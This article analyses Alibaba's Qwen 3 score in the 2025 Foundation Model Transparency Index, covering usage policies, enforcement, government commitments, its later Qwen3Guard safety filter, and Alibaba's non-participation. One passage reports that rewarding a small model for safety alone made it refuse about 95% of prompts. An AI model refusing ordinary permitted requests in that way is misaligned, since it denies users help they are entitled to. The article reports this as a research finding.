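Qwen Chat users must be at least 18 and may not create content for political campaigns, promote extremism, spread misinformation, make sexually explicit material or provide tailored medical, legal or financial advice. Almost none of these rules apply to people who download the weights, because of the Apache license. "No restrictions" counts as a clear answer under the index's scoring, so Alibaba earned both points.

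Alibaba's credit for enforcement rests on weaker evidence. To earn it, a company has to describe how it detects, reviews and responds to violations, and one line reserving the right to close accounts is not enough. Alibaba offers one line saying that it "may use automated detection and monitoring mechanisms" to find and act on violations. It describes no human review or penalties, while DeepSeek lists warnings, restrictions, suspensions and bans. Alibaba also publishes no figures on enforcement.

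Alibaba also doesn't explain how its rules differ between countries, although it mentions in its cloud terms that they may. The differences could be large. One DeepSeek user agreement bars prompts that lead to content subverting state power or damaging the honor of the state, which goes well beyond the Qwen Chat rules that the scorers cite. Alibaba's evidence doesn't show whether Qwen users in China face similar limits.

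### China's AI Safety and Security Commitments

Alibaba's last point was for commitments to government. The criterion requires "an exhaustive list of commitments" to government bodies wherever the company offers its model. The only evidence is that Alibaba takes part in China's AI Safety and Security Commitments, a voluntary framework. The scorers wrote that this "suffices".

The evidence probably doesn't meet the criterion as worded. Alibaba offers Qwen in many countries, and nothing in the evidence shows that it has made no other commitments. The list the scorers link to is also not Alibaba's own, but is on a page of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. A strict scorer could have withheld the point and left Alibaba with 25. DeepSeek earned the same point for the same framework, so withholding it from both companies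 would not have changed the gap between them.

DeepSeek objected to comparing companies on this indicator, arguing that China relies on laws and regulatory oversight rather than only on voluntary commitments. Stanford CRFM published this comment with DeepSeek's score. Wan and colleagues similarly caution that the index may miss government oversight in China.

Alibaba's score doesn't show that nobody oversees its models or that it never tests them for risks. The index measures what the public can read, and a document that only a regulator sees doesn't help a developer in Brazil or a user in Germany. Alibaba could also have earned the point for coordination with government by naming the Chinese body it works with and the kind of evaluation involved. Disclosure only to regulators affects perhaps two or three of the 54 indicators and does little to explain the zeros on risks and mitigations.

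### What Alibaba published later

The index team gathered its evidence in May and June 2025. In October, Alibaba's model team published a much fuller safety document, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025). It presents a set of open models that screen prompts and answers in 119 languages. The models label each text safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means the verdict depends on the context. One version classifies finished text, and another checks an answer while the main model is still generating it.

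The filter checks for nine kinds of problem: violence, nonviolent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive falsehoods, copyright violations and jailbreaks. Weapons fall under violence and hacking under nonviolent crime. It has no separate category for biological weapons or for a model acting outside human control.

The filter works well, but the headline comparison overstates its performance. On seven English tests of prompts, the largest version averages 90.0 on F1, a standard accuracy score out of 100, against 87.0 for the best rival. The team got the 90.0 by running the filter in a strict and a loose mode and counting the better result on each test. In either mode alone, it averages about 86.

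In an experiment more relevant to the index, the team used the filter to train Qwen3-4B, a small Qwen 3 model, to be safer. It then tested the model on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A large Qwen model and WildGuard, an outside classifier, judged the answers. The table gives the results with reasoning switched on.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe answers, Qwen judge | Safe answers, WildGuard | Refusal rate | Score on GPQA, a science test |
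|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 55.9 |
| Rewarded for safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 53.1 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 51.2 |

Rewarding safety alone produced a model that refuses almost everything. The combined reward made the model much safer without making it refuse more often, but lowered its science test score by nearly five points. Before this training, 41% to 56% of the model's answers were unsafe, depending on the judge (first row). The prompts came from a collection built to provoke harmful answers, so ordinary users would see far fewer unsafe answers. Alibaba did not publish this kind of measurement when it released Qwen 3.

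The document's nine categories might earn the point for a risk taxonomy, since DeepSeek earned it with a shorter list, but Alibaba would need to confirm that it considered the same risks when building its flagship. The before-and-after results closely match the index's requirement for reporting the effect of mitigations, but they describe a 4-billion-parameter model, while the flagship has 235 billion parameters. The safer version is also a separate model, so the training method would not count as a mitigation in the flagship either.

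Alibaba seems unlikely to earn the point for risk evaluation, because the results came months after release and combine all harms into one number, while the index requires figures for most of the listed risks. The filter detects jailbreaks directly, which would strengthen Alibaba's claim to the point it already has for protections offered to outside developers. Alibaba could also earn the point for protecting its own products if it disclosed that Qwen Chat runs the filter.

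Alibaba removed cyberattack material from Qwen4-Max's training data, but this would probably not earn a mitigation point because the mitigation indicators cover only measures taken in post-training.

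## Alibaba's response and what a reply could have changed

Alibaba had three chances to add to the evidence on Qwen 3 or correct it, and apparently took none of them:

- **Late April 2025:** The index team asked 23 companies, including Alibaba, to write a transparency report. Those that agreed had four weeks, and up to two more if they asked.
- **August and September 2025:** The team sent all thirteen companies their draft reports, with a provisional score and a reason for each indicator. Companies had a week for a first reply, and many then went through long email exchanges and online meetings with the team.
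- **Before publication in December 2025:** The team sent each company its final report to check.

Wan and colleagues name two companies, Anthropic and DeepSeek, that wrote no report but responded to their draft scores. They also thank people at ten companies for engaging with the project. That list is incomplete, since it omits DeepSeek, but Alibaba and Midjourney are the only two of the thirteen companies that appear in neither group. The team tried to reach Alibaba and its Chinese rivals, and thanks four people for their help. They don't say whether Alibaba declined the April request or never answered it.

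Searches in English and Chinese found no public statement about the index by Alibaba or its Qwen team. One may still exist, and the lack of search results doesn't explain why Alibaba didn't take part.

### Most companies stayed out

Alibaba was one of 16 companies, out of 23, that wrote no report. The share of companies that wrote one fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23). All seven had also taken part in 2024.

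The rate fell partly because the team asked a different set of developers. None of the five Chinese developers on the 2025 list wrote a report. Without them, the rate would have been 7 of 18, or 39%, still only about half the 2024 rate.

Some companies explained why they declined, though Wan and colleagues don't reveal which company gave which reason. One said it doesn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That last reason is hard to accept, because IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses and took the top three places in the ranking.

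The six companies that the team scored without a report of their own differed in how much contact they had with it.

| Company | Wrote a report in 2024 | Contact in 2025, according to the paper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Responded to its draft scores | 46 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Responded to its draft scores | 32 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | None mentioned | 26 |
| Mistral | Yes | Six people thanked | 18 |
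| Midjourney | Not scored | None mentioned | 14 |
| xAI | Not scored | Two people thanked | 14 |

The two companies that responded have the two highest scores in this group. That is consistent with replies raising scores, but six companies are too few to show it, and the paper doesn't give the two companies' scores from before they replied.

### What companies gained by replying

On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators at the reply stage, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. Most changes came from information the companies provided, and a few came from the team making its scoring more consistent. Alibaba's score could therefore have changed slightly without a reply, but the paper doesn't give its earlier score.

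The average gain of 9.71 points probably covers only the seven companies that wrote their own reports, so a reply from Alibaba would not necessarily have raised its score from 26 to about 36. Gains in whole points can average 9.71 only if there were seven companies, with 68 points in total. Those companies had already shown that they were willing to answer questions. Alibaba might have gained less because it was less willing, or more because it hadn't yet told the team anything.

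Qwen Chat's privacy policy lets Alibaba use chat data to improve its models, but according to Stanford CRFM's scoring notes, Alibaba missed two points on user data because it doesn't disclose which other products contribute data. If none do, a one-sentence reply saying so, with a link to the policy that users see, would probably have earned both points.

The scorers also appear to have misclassified some of Alibaba's own products. To earn the point for internal products, a company has to name the five largest products of its own that use the model. The scorers listed only Quark, Alibaba's assistant app. They counted the assistant in DingTalk, a workplace app, and two assistants on the shopping site Taobao as products built by outsiders, although Alibaba owns both DingTalk and Taobao. With Qwen Chat, that makes five. Alibaba would still have had to confirm that these are its largest and that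 they run on Qwen 3, but it could have done that in a short email.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the gap is mainly due to unpublished information that companies put in their reports. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies with their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. So by not replying, Alibaba probably lost the most points on data and computing power, where outsiders can find little information.

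The other possible explanation is that companies that don't write reports are more secretive in general. To test this, the team looked at six indicators that depend on things anyone can see, such as open weights, a change log or terms of use, so writing a report shouldn't affect them much. Companies that wrote one averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, so general secrecy seems to be part of the explanation. Alibaba earned four, missing only training code and a guide to responsible use. By this rough test, it is no more secretive than most companies that didn't write a report, and only slightly more secretive than those that did.

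### Twenty points for admitting to having nothing

Companies can also earn many of the points by disclosing that they don't have the policy or practice in question. The scoring rules explicitly allow this for 20 of the 74 indicators on which Alibaba scored zero. The rules for a 21st, on working with governments to evaluate a released model, don't mention it, but the example answer includes "We do not coordinate with any government entities".

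Alibaba could not have honestly claimed all 20 points, because some of the statements would be false.

| Would a statement of absence be true of Alibaba? | Indicators | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Probably not, judging by its own documents | Mitigation list, mitigations matched to risks, effect of mitigations, reproducible mitigation tests, enforcement figures, regional differences in rules | 6 |
| Doubtful | Free research access, limits on the model's behavior, protection of its own products, detection of AI-generated content | 4 |
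| Unknown | Testing before release, contracted evaluators, protection against theft, risk thresholds, bug bounty, process for disclosing flaws, safe harbor, guide to responsible use, review body, whistleblower protection | 10 |

To earn the four mitigation points this way, Alibaba would have to declare that it does nothing to reduce risks. But it rewarded Qwen 3 for accurate answers in order to reduce hallucination, and it labeled its training data for safety. It also can't easily deny enforcing its rules, since its terms mention automated detection of violations. It can't simply declare that there are no differences between regions, because its cloud terms refer to possible ones.

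The four doubtful cases depend on details:

- **Free research access:** Alibaba Cloud runs research programs with universities, and these may or may not include free use of Qwen.
- **Limits on behavior:** Qwen 3 refuses some requests, so it would be odd to claim that Alibaba puts no limits on what the model does.
- **Its own products:** Qwen Chat's terms forbid prompts meant to get around its "controls or restrictions", which suggests that it has some.
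- **Detection:** Alibaba has a tool for spotting AI-generated images, but it could perhaps truthfully report that it has none for text from Qwen 3.

Nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether a reply could have earned points on the other ten indicators. The scorers found no information on any of them, but a company of Alibaba's size may well have, for example, a whistleblower policy that they missed. If so, Alibaba could have earned the point by describing it.

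Ten more points would have raised Alibaba's score to 36 and put it in seventh place, just above OpenAI, if no other company had also gained points. Adding the four doubtful points would have raised it to 40 and sixth place. Alibaba would have had to make false statements to gain all 20 points, which would have tied it with Anthropic at 46.

A company can meet six further indicators by admitting that it lacks the information. Alibaba might truthfully report that it doesn't know how its annotators are treated or which outside products use Qwen most. It could hardly claim to have no data on business customers, because it sells Qwen to them through its own cloud service and has published a count of 90,000 deployments. For the other three indicators, on energy, carbon emissions and water, the admission counts only if the company depends on someone else, such as a cloud provider, for the figures.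 Alibaba would struggle to show this because it has its own cloud business.

Companies earn no points for refusing to answer, even when they give a reason. Anthropic replied that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, and it got no points for them. Google acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 30 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33.

### Disclosure is not the same as safety

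If Alibaba announced that it had no bug bounty, no safe harbor and no risk thresholds, its score under these rules would rise by three points, but the safety of Qwen 3 would not change. The announcement would still help researchers and business customers, who currently have to guess. A researcher who knew there was no safe harbor could decide whether testing Qwen Chat was worth the legal risk, and a business customer who knew there were no risk thresholds could ask why.

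A company that tests its model thoroughly but publishes nothing gets no points for testing. A company with a policy can even have to disclose more to earn a point than a company without one. To earn the point for whistleblower protection, a company with a policy has to explain what protection it offers, how it investigates reports and whether anyone outside the company oversees the process, while a company with no policy only has to say so in one sentence. Such admissions take little effort, but they might hurt the company's reputation, since critics and customers could quote them for years.

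Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. In 2025 they gave companies a sample answer for every indicator for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format. IBM still had to have the information and be willing to publish it, but a company with the same information and nobody assigned to fill in the form would have scored far lower.

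Stanford HAI argues instead that the scores mainly reflect how far each company chooses to prioritize transparency. The two views are compatible if answering the index is itself a sign of priorities. That is only partly convincing for Alibaba, which apparently ignored the questionnaire but disclosed a lot without being asked, publishing a long technical report and open weights for Qwen 3.

### The case for scoring companies that don't take part

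Wan and colleagues could have scored only the seven companies that wrote reports. They decided against it because, although company-written reports give the fullest picture, relying on them alone would have left out important developers that won't write them, such as Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI. Stanford HAI also argues that information held inside AI companies is a public good because outsiders need it to oversee the technology and limit its harms. On this view, the public has an interest in information about Qwen 3 whether or not Alibaba agrees to be assessed.

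Leaving out companies that don't reply would also give the most secretive ones a strong reason to stay silent, since they would avoid a low score. The industry would then look more transparent as more of them dropped out. If the index had counted only the seven companies that submitted reports, its 2025 average would have been 54 instead of 41.

The ranking mixes two methods of gathering information. Google could put unpublished facts in its report, while Alibaba's score depends on what the team and its AI agent could find. The team analyzes all thirteen companies in the same way and acknowledges this difference, but readers can't tell how much of the gap between Google's 41 and Alibaba's 26 comes from the method. It is fairer to compare Alibaba with the other five companies whose reports the team wrote. Alibaba ranks third of those six, one point above their average. Even this comparison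 isn't perfect, because Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to their drafts.

Sending drafts to companies that haven't taken part reduces the problem, since they can correct mistakes with little effort. DeepSeek responded to its draft by objecting to the indicator on government commitments, and Alibaba could also have raised objections without writing a report.

### No later edition so far

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a fourth edition, or of any plan by Alibaba to take part in one. Wan and colleagues published their paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025, but it is a separate annual survey of the whole field.

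The team seems to intend another edition, since it predicts in the 2025 paper that the EU's training-data summaries will raise scores in "the 2026 FMTI and beyond". Alibaba's score could rise even if the company ignored the next request too, because the law requires the summary whether or not a company cooperates with the index. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation they prepare for regulators, is voluntary. Alibaba had not signed any part of it when the 2025 edition came out, and neither had AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta or Midjourney.
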